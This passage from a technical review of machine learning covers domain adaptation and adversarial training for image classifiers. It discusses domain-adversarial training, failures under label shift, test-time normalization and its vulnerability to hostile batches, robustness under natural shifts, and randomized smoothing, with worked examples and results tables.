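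The first results, from 2015, were good on several pairs of image datasets. The table gives accuracy on the target dataset. The last column gives the accuracy of a network trained with target labels, which shows how much room for improvement there was.

| Source → target | No adaptation | Domain-adversarial | Trained on target labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits → the same digits over colour photographs | 52.3% | 76.7% | 96.0% |
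| Synthetic numbers → photographed house numbers | 86.7% | 91.1% | 92.2% |
| House numbers → handwritten digits | 54.9% | 73.9% | 99.4% |
| Synthetic traffic signs → real traffic signs | 79.0% | 88.7% | 99.8% |

The method did not improve on an accuracy of about 25% when transferring from handwritten digits to house numbers. On Amazon reviews, a small domain-adversarial network was only 0.2 percentage points more accurate than the same network without the discriminator, averaged over twelve pairs of product categories.

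The review experiments also gave an early sign that target accuracy does not depend only on how similar the features are across product categories. Another method, which learns features by reconstructing inputs from corrupted copies, improved target accuracy even though it increased the proxy distance between the categories.

Choosing settings such as α is difficult without target labels. For the review experiments, Ganin and colleagues used reverse validation. They trained a model, used it to label the target inputs, and trained a second model to adapt from those labelled inputs back to the source. They kept the settings whose second model did best on held-out source examples, where the true labels are known. *Discriminator-free adversarial domain adaptation for robust speech classification* (2026) instead selects all settings by accuracy on held-out source data. *XPASS-Vis* (2026), a benchmark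 for predicting people's aesthetic ratings of images, chooses the schedule for α that keeps the discriminator's accuracy close to 50%.

Later evaluations suggest that the method still performs well compared with its successors, but that the choice of pretrained network matters more than the adaptation method. *Simulations of Common Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Algorithms for Image Classification* (2025) re-ran it on Office-31, a set of pictures of office objects from three sources. With the same network as in the original paper, but with early stopping and better settings, its average accuracy was 2.8% higher. Older methods in general performed comparably to newer ones.

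*PAS* (2026) summarizes earlier, less encouraging comparisons of adaptation methods in general. Good pretraining without target data beat the best adaptation methods applied to weaker networks. With a modern pretrained network, older adaptation methods did better than newer ones, no method won on every benchmark, and adaptation sometimes reduced accuracy. Without pretraining, none of the methods did better than training on source data alone. Researchers still use domain-adversarial training, for example as the main adaptation method in *Characterizing Datasets to Anticipate Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Performance for Radiographic Pneumonia Detection* (2026).

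### When class proportions differ

Adaptation can reduce accuracy because it lowers the two measurable terms of the bound without controlling λ. In an example from Wu and colleagues, half of the source pictures show dogs and half show cats, while in the target 25% show dogs and 75% show cats. Suppose training succeeds completely, so that the features have the same distribution in source and target and the label head makes no mistakes on the source.

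The label head predicts "dog" for 50 of every 100 source pictures. Its only input is the features, which have the same distribution in the target, so it also predicts "dog" for 50 of every 100 target pictures. Only 25 of those 100 show dogs, so at least 25 cats are mislabelled and target accuracy cannot exceed 75%. In general, with two classes, perfect alignment and no source error, the target error is at least the difference between either class's proportions in the source and the target.

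Allowing some source errors does not solve the problem. If the label head predicts "dog" for a share q of the pictures, its source error is at least |q − 0.5| and its target error is at least |q − 0.25|, so the two errors add up to at least 0.25.

The source error and the discrepancy are both zero in the original example, so the bound implies that λ is at least 25% for the aligned features. A classifier that recognized cats and dogs in any surroundings would make λ zero on the original pictures, but alignment has thrown away information that this classifier needs. The example also satisfies the definition of covariate shift, because every picture keeps its correct label. However, the relation between labels and *features* changes, since some target cats now have the features of source dogs.

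Alignment can fail even when the source and target have equal class proportions. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, give an example in which each input is a single number. Source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and those above −1/2 have label 1. Target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and those below 3/2 have label 1. A classifier that outputs 1 between −1/2 and 3/2 and 0 elsewhere is always right. If the feature extractor adds 1 to every source input and subtracts 1 from every target input, both sets of features are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and match perfectly. However, label 1 now belongs to the upper half in the source and the lower half in the target. At every point, any classifier is right on one distribution and wrong on the other, so its two error rates sum to 1 and λ rises from 0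 to 1.

Zhao and colleagues also prove a lower limit that covers imperfect alignment. It uses the Jensen-Shannon distance, a measure between 0 and 1 of how different two distributions are. Let d_Y be this distance between the label proportions of source and target, and d_Z the distance between their features. If d_Y is at least d_Z, then

err_P + err_Q ≥ ½ (d_Y − d_Z)²

For the cats and dogs with perfect alignment, this bound gives 2.4%, far below the 25% from direct counting. In the example with numbers it gives zero, although the errors add up to 1. It still shows that the error can't be low on both distributions if the label proportions differ much more than the features do. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) concludes that methods that align features and minimize the source error are "fundamentally flawed" when label proportions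 change.

*Robust Domain Adaptation* (2020) points to a mathematical reason why a discriminator cannot fix this. A second network can search for the discrepancy during training because it is a maximum over classifiers, but finding the joint error, which is a minimum over classifiers, would require target labels.

Experiments agree closely with the theory. Wu and colleagues made a synthetic dataset with two classes that were equally common in the source but split 10% to 90% in the target. In theory, perfect alignment limits accuracy on this dataset to 60%. A network trained only on the source reached 89.4% on the target, and domain-adversarial training reduced this to 59.1%. When the target classes were also equally common, domain-adversarial training exceeded 99%.

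Zhao and colleagues tracked the accuracy of domain-adversarial networks as they trained on three datasets of digits with different proportions of each digit. Target accuracy rose quickly for fewer than ten iterations and then slowly declined, while source accuracy kept improving. A developer without target labels would not see the decline. Nor could they detect it from a discriminator accuracy of 50%, which *XPASS-Vis* uses to choose its schedule, because perfect alignment produces that same accuracy.

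In *Transferable Adversarial Training*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2019) measured the joint error λ on VisDA-2017, where the source images are computer-generated and the target images are photographs. For several trained networks, they fitted a new classifier to the features of labelled examples from both distributions, using the target labels only for this measurement. λ was substantially higher with domain-adversarial features than with those of an ordinary pretrained network. Even so, domain-adversarial training raised target accuracy from 40.2% to 63.7%. A larger λ makes the best achievable result worse, but the ordinary network was so far from its best result that alignment still helped.

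### Relaxed alignment

Wu and colleagues' solution is to stop asking for identical distributions. They require only that no feature value be more than 1 + β times as common in the target as in the source:

Q(z)/P(z) ≤ 1 + β for every feature value z

This limits the density ratio between target and source, but for features instead of inputs. Every region of feature space that contains target examples must also contain source examples, though the proportions may differ. In the cats and dogs example, the limit must be at least 0.75/0.5 = 1.5, so β must be at least 0.5. All target cats can then have the same features as source cats, and all target dogs the same features as source dogs.

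One way to train with this condition is to rank the source examples in each batch by the discriminator's score for how closely they resemble target examples, and use only the top 1/(1 + β) as source examples in the alignment loss. With β = 1, half of the source examples can remain unmatched, so the features do not have to compensate for classes that are less common in the target.

The best versions of relaxed alignment reached 99.9% accuracy on the synthetic data. Wu and colleagues also tested it on two sets of handwritten digits, MNIST and USPS. The source always included all ten digits, but in some tests the target included only five. The last column of the table shows results for the sorting method with β = 4.

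| Source → target | Target digits | No adaptation | Domain-adversarial | Relaxed alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST → USPS | 0–4 | 74.3% | 50.0% | 81.0% |
| MNIST → USPS | 5–9 | 59.5% | 28.2% | 60.8% |
| MNIST → USPS | 0–9 | 66.7% | 78.5% | 82.0% |
| USPS → MNIST | 0–4 | 69.4% | 57.6% | 83.5% |
| USPS → MNIST | 5–9 | 30.3% | 37.1% | 41.1% |
| USPS → MNIST | 0–9 | 49.4% | 81.9% | 75.6% |

Domain-adversarial training reduced accuracy in three of the four tests with missing digits. Relaxed alignment improved accuracy in all four, though by only 1.3 points in one. With all digits present, relaxed alignment was better in one direction and worse in the other.

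The right β depends on the class proportions in the target, which the developer does not know. The original problem returns if β is too small, while too large a β weakens the guarantee because the source-error term in the bound grows in proportion to 1 + β. Some versions were also unstable. On the synthetic data, one averaged 66.4% at β = 2, with a standard deviation of 41 points between runs.

Relaxed alignment can also match the wrong classes, for example by giving all target cats the features of source dogs. The training objective does not rule this out. Wu and colleagues prove that it cannot happen if each cluster of target inputs has a single label and partly overlaps with the source. Suppose that the source contains small and medium-sized cats and dogs, and the target contains medium-sized and large ones. A continuous feature extractor cannot map one connected group of cats to two regions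 with a gap between them, so the features of large cats stay in the same region as those of medium-sized cats. The assumption would not hold for white-background pictures and ordinary photographs if the two sets had nothing in common, and developers most need an alternative to weighting when there is no overlap.

### Training on examples between the two distributions

Transferable adversarial training (Liu et al.) freezes the features of a pretrained network and trains only a small classifier and a discriminator on top of them. The joint error λ therefore stays at its value for the pretrained features instead of growing.

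The method generates new feature vectors to bridge the gap between source and target. It starts from the features of a source example and typically takes ten steps. Each step moves the features along the gradient of the discriminator's loss, which makes them look more like target features, and along the gradient of the classifier's loss. A third term pulls them back towards the starting point. Target examples go through the same procedure without the classifier's loss, because they have no labels.

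The classifier then trains on the original source examples and the generated ones, which keep the labels of the source examples they came from. It also learns to give the same answer for each target example before and after the change. The discriminator also trains on the generated examples, which would otherwise drift further and further away.

This method is close to ordinary adversarial training, but it changes features instead of pixels, and some of the changes move features towards the target distribution. It similarly assumes that the original label is still correct for a generated example. The method is meant to improve accuracy on unaltered target inputs, and robustness to attacks on target inputs needs a separate loss.

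On Office-31, the method reached an average accuracy of 88.4%, compared with 82.7% for domain-adversarial training and 76.1% for a pretrained network without adaptation. On VisDA-2017, it reached 71.9%, compared with 63.7% and 40.2% for the same two baselines. A stronger form of domain-adversarial training, in which the discriminator also receives the classifier's predictions, reached 87.5% on Office-31 and 70.0% on VisDA-2017.

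Liu and colleagues also tested the method with parts removed. Accuracy on Office-31 was still 86.8% without the steps that fool the discriminator and 85.8% without the steps that fool the classifier. Most of the gain over the unadapted network therefore does not depend on moving examples towards the other distribution.

### Shift multiaccuracy

The previous two methods try to keep λ from growing. Stavropoulos instead improves the bound itself, by removing the source error from it. The key quantity is the shift multiaccuracy error of a classifier h:

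SMAE(h) = max over f in F of ( Pr_Q[h(x) ≠ f(x)] − Pr_P[y ≠ f(x)] )

If this quantity is small, h disagrees with each classifier f on the target at most slightly more often than f is wrong on the source. A developer can estimate the quantity because its definition uses labels only from the source.

It limits the target error as follows. Let f* again be the classifier that achieves λ. The target error of h is at most err_Q(f*) plus the rate at which h and f* disagree on the target. By the definition of SMAE, that rate is at most err_P(f*) + SMAE(h). The two errors of f* add up to λ, so

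err_Q(h) ≤ λ + SMAE(h)

The remaining step is to make SMAE small. The same quantity with P in place of Q is the ordinary multiaccuracy error, a measure from research on algorithmic fairness. Known algorithms can make it smaller than any chosen ε using only source data, provided that they can call on a learner that finds nearly the best classifier in F. Moving from source to target adds at most the discrepancy, which gives

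err_Q(h) ≤ λ + disc + ε

The older bound has an extra term for the source error because its proof assumes that h and f* never make the same mistake. Multiaccuracy limits their disagreement directly, so the new proof doesn't need that assumption.

Suppose there is no shift and 10% of labels are randomly wrong. The best classifier then has 10% error on both distributions, so λ is 20%. The older bound guarantees that its error is at most 30%, while the new bound guarantees an error of at most about 20% for a multiaccurate classifier. But a classifier with the better guarantee can still be less accurate. For example, a multiaccurate classifier can match the noise rate by giving the most likely label 90% of the time and the other label 10% of the time. It is then wrong on 18% of examples (2 × 0.9 × 0.1), compared with 10% for the best classifier.

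The new bound still contains λ, which no method can remove in general, and the discrepancy. Stavropoulos uses the same measure to strengthen the definition of TDS learning, in which the learner may reject a test set that differs too much from the training data.

### Adaptation at test time

The methods described so far need target inputs during training. Test-time adaptation instead adjusts a trained model while it is in use. Karatsiolis and Kamilaris (2025), in *Domain Adaptation via Feature Refinement*, distinguish test-time methods that use only the test inputs from those that also need the training data.

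A simple version, which Schneider and colleagues studied in 2020, applies to networks with batch normalization. These networks subtract a mean from each feature and divide by a standard deviation. During training, both numbers come from the current batch, but a deployed network normally uses fixed values from the source data. If fog makes every picture paler, the fixed values no longer fit, and later layers receive inputs on a different scale from the one they were trained on. Recomputing the mean and standard deviation from a batch of foggy pictures restores the scale without labels or changes to the weights.

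This alignment is limited because it matches only the mean and spread of each feature. Rescaling each feature separately leaves the correlations between features unchanged. Karatsiolis and Kamilaris argue that batch normalization also removes these correlations, but their derivation holds only if the features are uncorrelated to begin with. Their method combines recomputed statistics with a second network that learns to reproduce the first network's features on both source and target inputs.

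Recomputing the statistics can also fail when class proportions change. For example, a feature might equal 1 for dogs and −1 for cats. In a batch with equal numbers of each, the mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 1, so normalizing leaves the values unchanged. In a batch with 90% cats, the mean is −0.8 and the standard deviation is 0.6, so the value becomes −0.33 for cats and 3 for dogs. In a batch that contains only cats, the mean is −1, and subtracting it leaves 0 for every picture, so the feature no longer contains information about the animal.

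The method also makes each prediction depend on the other inputs in the batch, some of which may come from an attacker. Suppose a feature has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on 90 honest inputs, and an attacker adds ten inputs on which it equals 10. The batch mean becomes 1 and the standard deviation about 3.1. An honest input with a feature value of 1 is now normalized to 0 instead of 1, so its prediction may change even though nobody altered the input. A threat model that only limits the change to each input does not cover this attack, and a test of robust accuracy with fixed statistics would not detect it.

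Mixing the batch statistics with the fixed ones from training reduces the attacker's influence. If the batch mean gets a weight of 10%, the ten hostile inputs move the mean by 0.1 instead of 1. But the model also corrects for only a tenth of a real change in the mean, such as the one caused by fog.

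## How adversarially trained models behave when inputs shift naturally

Adversarial training prepares a network for small, deliberate changes to each input. After deployment, the network may also receive pictures with fog, unfamiliar backgrounds or the characteristics of another camera, none of which were in its training data. Under such a shift, its clean accuracy may be higher or lower than that of a network with standard training. Its robust accuracy, which developers usually measure on pictures like the training data, may fall. Both depend on which features the network has learned to use.

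### Robust and non-robust features

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) attributes adversarial examples to the patterns that ordinary networks learn. Some patterns predict the label well but are so faint that a tiny change to the picture can reverse them. Ordinary training minimizes only the average loss, so a pattern people cannot see is as useful as a visible one that predicts the label equally well.

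Their definitions apply to two classes, with y equal to 1 or −1. A feature is any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. It has two scores:

usefulness = E[ y f(x) ]

robust usefulness = E[ min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of y f(x + δ) ]

A useful feature is robust if its robust usefulness is also positive, and non-robust otherwise. Suppose one feature equals y for 80% of pictures and −y for the rest, and an attacker can shift it by at most 0.1. Its usefulness is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and its robust usefulness is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. Another feature equals y for 95% of pictures and −y for the rest, so its usefulness is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9. But it adds up a faint pattern over thousands of pixels, and small changes to all of them can shift it by 2, so its robust usefulness is 0.9 − 2 = −1.1. Ordinary training gives the second feature more weight, although it points to the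 wrong label under attack. Adversarial training suppresses it because the loss includes the attack.

To test the account, Ilyas and colleagues built training sets in which only non-robust features matched the labels. They took a CIFAR-10 picture of, say, a dog and chose another class at random, such as "cat". They altered the picture slightly until an ordinary network classified it as a cat, then labeled it "cat". Most of the resulting pictures look mislabeled to a person. Yet a new network trained on them correctly classified 63.3% of unaltered test pictures, compared with 95.3% after training on the original data and 10% for guessing. The slight changes were almost the only link between pictures and labels, so the network must have learned patterns from them that also occur in ordinary pictures.

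Random labels can leak a little information about visible features. Another version of the experiment rules this out by replacing each class label with a fixed alternative, so that all dogs, for example, are labeled as cats. A network that learned the visible shape of a dog from this set would classify real dogs as cats. Accuracy on the original test pictures was still 43.7%. On a subset of ImageNet, accuracy was 87.9% with random labels and 64.4% with fixed replacements, compared with 96.6% for ordinary training.

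Ilyas and colleagues also tried to remove the non-robust features. For each training picture, they started from an unrelated picture and changed it until an adversarially trained network computed nearly the same features for both. They gave the new picture the training picture's label. A network trained in the ordinary way on these new pictures had good clean accuracy and substantial robust accuracy. When they repeated the procedure using the features of an ordinary network, the resulting network had good clean accuracy but almost no robust accuracy.

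In a simplified model with two normally distributed classes, Ilyas and colleagues prove that adversarial training finds the correct class centres but overestimates the spread of the data around them. The overestimate is proportionally largest in the directions where the true spread is smallest, and small changes in those directions mislead an ordinary classifier most. The adversarially trained classifier gives these directions less weight even though they are useful, which helps to explain why adversarial training lowers accuracy on clean inputs. Adversarial examples can also arise without non-robust features, and Ilyas and colleagues cite Preetum Nakkiran, who constructed some that do not exploit them.

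### Noise, blur and fog

Adversarial training should also help against natural shifts that disrupt the same faint patterns. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Lopes and colleagues (2019) found that whether it helps depends on the spatial frequency of the change. A picture is a sum of wave patterns. Low frequencies describe gradual changes in brightness and colour, and high frequencies describe fine detail. They added one wave pattern at a time to every test picture and measured the error for each frequency.

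The ordinary network was robust to low-frequency perturbations but not to middle- and high-frequency ones. Adversarial training improved robustness to middle and high frequencies but reduced it for low ones. Among common corruptions, it likewise helps with noise and blur, which mainly affect fine detail, but hurts with fog and changes in contrast. Under fog, it reduced accuracy from 85.7% to 55.3%.

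The same work also gives evidence for non-robust features that doesn't involve adversarial attacks. Networks reached about 50% accuracy when trained and tested on ImageNet pictures filtered to keep only the highest frequencies. These pictures look uniformly grey to a person. An adversarially trained network cannot rely on such detail, so it depends more on the coarse structure that fog obscures.

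### Backgrounds and other spurious correlations

Some features are easy to see and hard for an attacker to change, but still unreliable. If most training pictures of water birds show water, the background predicts the label, but not for a duck photographed on a lawn. Researchers call this link between background and label a spurious correlation, and call the features that determine the label, such as the bird's shape, core features. In *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) show that adversarial training can make networks rely more on spurious features.

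Their theory uses a linear model that predicts y as θ·x. An attacker who may change x within a limit ε can raise the squared error on an example to

( |y − θ·x| + ε‖θ‖ )²

‖θ‖ is how far an attacker with ε = 1 can move the prediction, and the norm depends on the threat model. It is the largest absolute weight for an ℓ1 attack (which limits the total size of the changes), the ordinary length of θ for an ℓ2 attack, and the sum of the absolute weights for an ℓ∞ attack. The next table gives ‖θ‖ for a model with one core and one background feature that are nearly copies of each other.

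| Weights on core and background | ℓ1 attack | ℓ2 attack | ℓ∞ attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/2 and 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 1 |
| 1/2 and 1/6, background values three times as large | 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.67 |

When a model also uses the background, an ℓ1 or ℓ2 attacker must divide a limited budget between two features. An ℓ∞ attacker can change every feature by the full ε, so the background helps only if its values are larger than the core feature's and it therefore needs less weight. Relying on the background also raises the ordinary error, because it predicts the label less well than the core feature, but for a large enough ε the protection outweighs this increase.

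Moayeri and colleagues tested 20 adversarially trained ImageNet networks: two architectures, each trained against ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks with five limits on perturbation size. On ImageNet-C, which adds corruptions such as noise and blur but leaves the backgrounds in place, all networks kept roughly the same fraction of their ordinary ImageNet accuracy. On ObjectNet, for which people photographed household objects in their own homes, the fraction was lower after adversarial training. ObjectNet changes the viewpoint and rotation of objects as well as their backgrounds, so this comparison alone does not show that backgrounds are the reason.

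Tests that change only the background are more direct. One test replaced each picture's background with one from another picture of either the same class or a random class. The random-class backgrounds reduced accuracy by a relative 9.7% for an ordinary ResNet50 and 18.9% for a ResNet50 trained against strong ℓ2 attacks. In absolute terms, the accuracy gap was larger than for ordinary networks in nine of the ten ℓ2 models but only five of the ten ℓ∞ models. On Waterbirds, a dataset that places land and water birds on both kinds of background, the same was true of all ten ℓ2 models and six of the ℓ∞ models.

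A spurious feature can improve robust accuracy as long as the correlation holds. Moayeri and colleagues tinted most CIFAR-10 pictures from five classes red and most pictures from the other five green. The more reliable the tint, the more accurate the network was under attack on test pictures with the same tints. Robust accuracy gained up to four times as much as clean accuracy.

These results are compatible with the account of Ilyas and colleagues. A background or a tint is robust in their sense because a perturbation bounded by a small ε cannot change it much, but that does not make it reliable in new surroundings. A change of surroundings is often covariate shift, since a duck on a lawn is still a duck and only the frequency of such pictures has changed.

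### When perturbations reduce reliance on spurious features

The mixed results for ℓ∞ attacks suggest that the trade-off has exceptions. In *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, Wang, Pan and Wang (2026) look for such exceptions using a simplified version of adversarial training. They fit a linear classifier to clean data, use it to perturb every training example, and fit a new classifier to the perturbed data. They then compare the accuracy of both classifiers on clean test data in which the spurious feature no longer predicts the label.

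The effect depends on the threat model, on how often the spurious feature agrees with the label in training, and on how well each feature separates the two classes:

- **ℓ2 perturbations** generally reduce accuracy on the shifted test data.
- **ℓ∞ perturbations with a moderate spurious correlation** increase accuracy for a wide range of feature separations.
- **ℓ∞ perturbations with a strong spurious correlation** increase accuracy if the core feature separates the classes better than the spurious one, and reduce it if the spurious feature separates them better.

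A rough calculation shows that adversarial training can make a classifier rely more or less on a spurious feature, depending on how often that feature agrees with the label. Suppose the core feature averages 1 for the positive class and −1 for the negative class. For positive examples, the spurious feature averages 2 when it agrees with the label and −2 when it disagrees. If it agrees 95% of the time, its average is 0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 2 = 1.8. An ℓ∞ attacker who moves both features by 0.1 then removes 10% of the core signal but only about 6% of the spurious one, so the adversarially trained classifier relies more on the spurious feature. If the spurious feature agrees only 60% of the time, its average is 0.4 and the same attack removes 25% of it, so the classifier relies more on the core feature.

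An ℓ2 attacker changes each feature in proportion to its weight in the first classifier. The formula for the best classifier implies that the spurious feature's weight is always small compared with its average signal, so the core feature loses a larger share of its signal than the spurious feature does.

Wang and colleagues confirmed the pattern on synthetic data, both with their simplified method and with adversarial training that computes new perturbations at every step. But the models were linear, the theoretical results used a very small ε of 0.01, and nobody can measure well how separable the features in real photographs are. A developer therefore cannot yet use these conditions to predict whether adversarial training will help on a particular dataset, and would learn more from testing the trained network on pictures with unusual backgrounds.

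### Robust accuracy under shift

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), the standard comparison of adversarially trained models, ranks them by their accuracy under AutoAttack on test images from the same distribution as the training data. AutoAttack combines several attacks and is stricter than almost all the evaluations in the models' original papers.

In *OODRobustBench*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) repeated such measurements on shifted images for 706 models, 187 of them from earlier work. They used four natural variants of each dataset, such as newly collected photographs or artistic renditions of the same classes, and 15 corruptions at five levels of severity. As in training, the attacker could change each pixel value by at most 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet (an ℓ∞ limit). Because each model needed 80 evaluations, they used an attack that gives similar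 results to AutoAttack but runs about 32 times faster.

Robust accuracy fell by an average of 18 percentage points for CIFAR-10 models trained against ℓ∞ attacks, 20 points for those trained against ℓ2 attacks and 27 points for ImageNet models. The CIFAR-10 models trained against ℓ∞ attacks lost 30 points under fog and 32 under changed contrast, but only 9 under Gaussian noise. Low-frequency changes such as fog and contrast therefore harm robust accuracy most, as they do clean accuracy.

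The table lists five of the CIFAR-10 models by training method. The last column gives their robust accuracy on ordinary test images against six attacks outside the training threat model, including larger perturbations, colour shifts and slight distortions of shape.

| Method | Clean | Clean, shifted pictures | Robust | Robust, shifted pictures | Robust, other attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BDM | 93.2% | 76.0% | 70.7% | 44.4% | 35.8% |
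| AS | 95.2% | 79.0% | 69.5% | 43.3% | 46.7% |
| HAT | 88.1% | 69.4% | 60.9% | 35.1% | 30.2% |
| HE | 85.1% | 66.9% | 53.8% | 32.4% | 46.2% |
| FBF | 83.3% | 64.9% | 43.3% | 25.3% | 24.8% |

Robust accuracy falls under shift partly because the model misclassifies more pictures even without an attack, and partly because attacks succeed more often on the rest. An attacker can make the BDM model misclassify about 24% of the ordinary pictures it would otherwise classify correctly, and about 42% of the shifted ones.

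Li and colleagues point out that the most robust models lose the most under shift, and conclude that progress on the standard test brings diminishing returns. This is true in percentage points. On shifted pictures, the BDM model in the first row of the table loses 26 points, while the FBF model in the last row loses 18. But the BDM model keeps 63% of its robust accuracy and the FBF model 58%, so the stronger model loses a smaller share.

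For most shifts, robust accuracy on shifted images rises roughly linearly with robust accuracy on ordinary images. A line through the first and last rows of the table has a slope of about 0.7 and reaches 65% for a model with perfect robust accuracy on ordinary images. A fit to all the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ models puts this limit at 66%, and the corresponding limits are 71% for CIFAR-10 with ℓ2 attacks and 43% for ImageNet. For ImageNet images with fog, the slope is only about 0.1, so a ten-point gain in robust accuracy on ordinary images corresponds to a gain of about one point under fog.

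The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's comparison scores 75.28%, and the linear fit to the table predicts that it would score about 48% on shifted images. The limits are less certain because they assume that the linear trend continues far beyond any existing model, and the models that depart from that trend are mostly the best ones.

Li and colleagues found that the rate at which two robust models agree on attacked pictures from shifted data also varies linearly with their agreement rate on attacked pictures from ordinary data. In their tests on one natural variant and one kind of noise, the line explained at least 95% of the variation. Measuring agreement requires no labels, so a developer can estimate robust accuracy on unlabelled deployment pictures.

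An average over many shifts can hide a severe failure. The HAT model lost 46 points of robust accuracy under Gaussian noise, five times the average loss. *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think* (2023) reports that a model's advantage at one severity may disappear when the shift becomes only slightly stronger, and finds similar brittleness in large pretrained models. Developers who expect fog should therefore test several densities of it rather than rely on a model's overall rank.

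Robustness to unfamiliar attacks is harder to predict. Among CIFAR-10 models trained against ℓ∞ attacks, accuracy under the training attack had almost no correlation with accuracy under attacks that distort shapes. The HE model ranked 70th on the standard test but third by average result on shifted images and other attacks.

Several changes raised robust accuracy on shifted pictures, including extra training data, real or synthetic, and newer network architectures. Methods designed only for corrupted pictures did not raise it. Two leading methods of this kind, CARD-Deck and PLAT, had 83.5% and 80.3% clean accuracy on the shifted CIFAR-10 pictures, more than any model in the table, but their robust accuracy was at most 1% even on ordinary pictures. A developer who cares only about natural corruptions would do better with such a method than with adversarial training. Combining the two approaches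 is not easy. One attempt, which trained against several attacks and treated each as a separate domain, had lower robust accuracy on shifted pictures (26.2%) than plain adversarial training with the same architecture (30.2%).

### Adaptation with a robust target loss

A developer with unlabelled target inputs can include them in adversarial training. *DART* (Wang, Hazimeh and colleagues, 2024) proves a version of the domain adaptation bound for the target error under attack. The source error term is unchanged, but the discrepancy and joint error terms use the worst version of the target data that the attacker can produce.

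The joint error cannot exceed the sum of the current classifier's source and target errors. Substituting that sum gives, apart from a term that shrinks with more data,

robust target error ≤ 3 × source error + max over allowed changes of ( divergence + 2 × target error )

where the divergence is a version of the discrepancy that does not depend on the classifier. The target error requires labels, so the method uses a model's own predictions, called pseudo-labels, in their place. Training then proceeds as follows:

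1. Train a network with ordinary domain-adversarial training and use it to assign pseudo-labels to the target pictures.
2. Change each target picture within the threat model to make it both easier to distinguish from source pictures and more likely to receive a label other than its pseudo-label.
3. Update the network to reduce the source loss, the divergence and the loss on the changed target pictures.
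4. Check accuracy on the target from time to time, and replace the model that assigns pseudo-labels whenever the current network is better.

The next table shows clean accuracy followed by robust accuracy under AutoAttack, averaged over all source-target pairs in each benchmark. The attacker could change each colour value by at most 2/255, a quarter of the usual limit for CIFAR-10.

| Training method | Digits | Office-Home | PACS | VisDA |
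|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain-adversarial only | 69.9% / 53.4% | 57.4% / 0.4% | 81.1% / 3.6% | 73.0% / 0.0% |
| Adversarial, source data only | 71.5% / 61.7% | 49.7% / 29.9% | 65.7% / 47.0% | 36.2% / 28.5% |
| Adversarial, target data with pseudo-labels | 73.8% / 68.6% | 52.7% / 39.8% | 82.0% / 69.6% | 77.7% / 69.6% |
| DART | 78.3% / 74.4% | 56.4% / 39.6% | 85.5% / 72.6% | 78.4% / 71.3% |

Domain-adversarial training gives almost no protection against attacks except on digits, and adversarial training on source data loses much of its benefit on the target data. Most of the improvement comes from attacking target images during training, and the simple method in the third row is enough to get it. Earlier work on robust adaptation had not tested that method. DART adds about six points of robust accuracy on digits and two or three on PACS and VisDA. On Office-Home, the version in the table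 adds nothing, although one that also attacks the source images reaches 41.6%.

Whether removing the divergence or the loss on target pictures lowered robust accuracy more depended on the datasets. With photographs as the source and sketches as the target, robust accuracy was 79.5% with the full method, 76.1% without the divergence and 60.6% without the target loss. With two datasets of digits, the corresponding figures were 66.5%, 44.8% and 53.3%.

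A developer without target labels probably could not match these figures, because Wang, Hazimeh and colleagues used labelled target pictures to choose the settings and to decide when to replace the model that assigns pseudo-labels. The method also has the same weakness as domain-adversarial training when class proportions change, because it still aligns source and target features.

### A defence that causes its own covariate shift

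Randomized smoothing can guarantee that no small change will alter a prediction. It adds many samples of random noise to an input, classifies each noisy copy and returns the most common class. Suppose that the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, that the most common class has probability p and that the runner-up has probability q. The prediction is then the same for every input within an ℓ2 distance of

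(σ/2) × ( Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q) )

where Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.5, p = 90% and q = 10%, this certified radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64. The guarantee applies to any input, including one from a shifted distribution, but it covers only the stability of the prediction. A wrong answer can have a large certified radius.

Noisy pictures are themselves a covariate shift for a classifier trained on clean ones. Diffusion-denoised smoothing therefore passes each noisy copy through a denoiser first. The denoiser is a diffusion model, a network trained to estimate the noise in a picture, and subtracts its estimate in a single step. As Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, point out, this replaces one shift with another. If the true noise is σe and the denoiser's estimate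 of it is σê, the classifier receives

x + σ(e − ê)

Because e and ê differ, the classifier receives pictures unlike its training data. The measured distance between original and denoised CIFAR-10 pictures grows with σ.

An earlier remedy was to train the classifier further on pictures that had been given random noise and then denoised. Hedayatnia and colleagues instead use adversarial training, in which the attacker looks for noise that will cause a harmful error once the picture is denoised. They add random noise to a training picture, denoise it and compute the classifier's loss. They then change the noise in the direction that raises the loss, denoise again and train the classifier on the new picture.

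On ImageNet, the new method raised the average certified radius, counting wrong predictions as zero, from the previous best of 1.311 to 1.367 at σ = 0.5 (4%) and from 2.113 to 2.212 at σ = 1 (5%). These figures are imprecise because they come from only 100 test images. On 500 CIFAR-10 test images at σ = 0.5, the average radius was 0.804 for a classifier trained only on clean images, 1.055 after further training with random noise, and 1.122 with the new method. Most of the gain therefore came from training the classifier on the denoiser's output at all, and the search for harmful noise added less.

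## Do adversarially trained features give better accuracy on new tasks?

In 2020, several groups found that adversarially trained networks often gave higher clean accuracy on new tasks than ordinary networks did, even though adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy on the original task. The gains were largest on low-resolution images, and when developers kept the features fixed or had few labelled examples. Among ordinary networks, by contrast, Simon Kornblith and colleagues had found in 2019 that those with higher ImageNet accuracy also tended to do better after transfer.

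### Twelve new tasks

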